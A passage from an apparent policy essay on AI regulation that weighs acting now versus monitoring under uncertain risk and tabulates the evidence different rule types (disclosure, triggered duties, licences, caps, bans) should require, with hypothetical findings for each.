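A maximin strategy instead favours acting now, because the worst outcome is a loss of 520 if the government acts now, 1,002 if it monitors but gets no warning, and 1,000 if it does neither. Maximin would still favour acting now if the probability of harm were one in a million and the rule cost 400 instead of 20. This result assumes that the rule can't cause a catastrophe of its own. If a president could use a licensing agency to put all advanced AI in the hands of one loyal company, the worst outcome of acting might be as bad as the harm the rule was meant to prevent.

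The example leaves out false alarms. If monitoring also triggers the rule in 10% of the cases where no harm is coming, the range of p in which monitoring is the best option narrows to between about 1.4% and 7.6%. Difficulty of repeal matters more than false alarms. If the rule ends up costing 60 because nobody can repeal it, monitoring beats acting now until p reaches about 25%. More severe harm lowers the threshold for acting now. If the harm costs 10,000, as an irreversible one might, the government should act now once p exceeds about 0.9%.

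If p has no basis, the calculation can't determine which option is right, and the chance of a timely warning may be just as much of a guess. The meaning of p is also unclear. Another reader of the 2024 essay pointed out that companies try to make AI controllable anyway, because customers want products that do what they ask. Nobody knows how much of that work would happen without a rule, so there is no clear baseline for measuring the risk.

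But the calculation does show which disagreements affect the decision. If 60% of warnings come in time, someone who believes the risk is 1% and someone who believes it is 3% should both choose monitoring, so they don't need to settle their dispute first. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) similarly recommends that when the evidence leaves several credible possibilities, an assessor should ask whether each would justify the same action.

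### Matching the evidence to the rule

The same paper says that the evidence an assessor requires should depend on how severe and reversible an error would be and what alternatives exist. It also recommends that assessors set the standard before testing where they can. For structural risks, these principles suggest requiring more evidence for more restrictive rules.

| Rule | Definition | Indicator | Causal evidence | Cost evidence | Review clause |
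|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and monitoring | A clear list of facts to report | A candidate measure, which may fail | A plausible path to harm | Hours spent on reporting | Ends after three years unless the data prove useful |
| Triggered duties | Conduct that an organisation can recognise in itself | A published threshold | Signs that cases above the threshold are riskier | Cost for the smallest organisation covered | Threshold reviewed every year |
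| Rebuttable presumptions | A harm specific enough to disprove | A measure with a known error rate | Past cases linking the measure to the harm | Cost of wrong presumptions and of contesting them | Regular count of successful rebuttals |
| Licences | Written grounds for refusal | Tests that an outsider can repeat | Evidence that the conditions prevent harm | Delay, lost products and effects on newcomers | Lapses unless the legislature renews it |
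| Caps | A fixed quantity, and a rule for who counts as one owner | A direct measure of that quantity | Evidence that harm rises near the cap | Value of the scale that owners give up | Fixed dates for raising or lowering the cap |
| Bans | Conduct narrow enough for a criminal court | An observable fact that proves a breach | Strong evidence of severe harm that milder rules can't prevent | Value of every use that the ban ends | A compulsory vote on renewal |

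Merger law already uses the third kind of rule. The court's criticisms about vulnerability, projected losses and cost in the MetLife case fall mostly under the causal and cost columns.

A rule is easier to judge if its supporters can name a finding that would change their minds. These imaginary rules and findings are examples.

| Example | A finding that would justify it | A finding that would count against it |
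|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure:** ministries report which decisions AI drafts | Ministries that report heavy use struggle most when the AI is unavailable | After three years, the reports predict no problems of any kind |
| **Triggered duty:** if AI drafts over half of an office's decisions, the office must test its reviewers with planted errors | Reviewers in these offices miss far more errors than reviewers elsewhere | Reviewers miss equally few errors in all offices |
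| **Presumption:** an office whose reviewers catch under 70% of planted errors lacks real control, unless it shows otherwise | Offices below 70% rarely correct real mistakes | Most offices below 70% prove that they correct mistakes in another way |
| **Licence:** suppliers need approval to sell AI that makes final decisions on benefits | In a trial, offices using approved systems can take decisions back, and others can't | Both groups do equally well, while small suppliers leave the market |
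| **Cap:** no owner may hold over 30% of a country's advanced computing capacity | Owners above 30% repeatedly cut off customers who have nowhere else to go | Customers change supplier within weeks, whatever the owner's share |
| **Ban:** nobody may deploy an AI-controlled weapon that one person can command alone | Exercises show that one officer could use such weapons against a legislature despite other safeguards | Remote shut-off stops every attempt, and a ban would cripple missile defence |

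The order is only approximate, because the burden a rule imposes depends on its breadth as well as its type. The ban on weapons that one person can command would affect a few military programmes, while a licence for every AI product would affect most of the economy. A legislature could reasonably ask for less evidence before passing the ban than before requiring the licence.

A government may also have good reason to skip the milder rules if a harm would be severe and permanent and monitoring is unlikely to give a warning in time. Waiting for each kind of evidence in turn could then be more reckless than acting without it. A law passed this way should be narrower and be reviewed sooner, since lawmakers would know less about its effects.

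A review clause that makes a rule lapse automatically gives companies a date by which to lobby against renewal, while a review without consequences lets a useless rule survive. Legislators can reduce both problems by writing into the law which results would end the rule. For example, the duty to plant errors could end if reviewers caught at least 90% of them for three years in a row, and continue otherwise. Without such a number, officials could reinterpret the results after seeing them, as AI companies can with their own thresholds.
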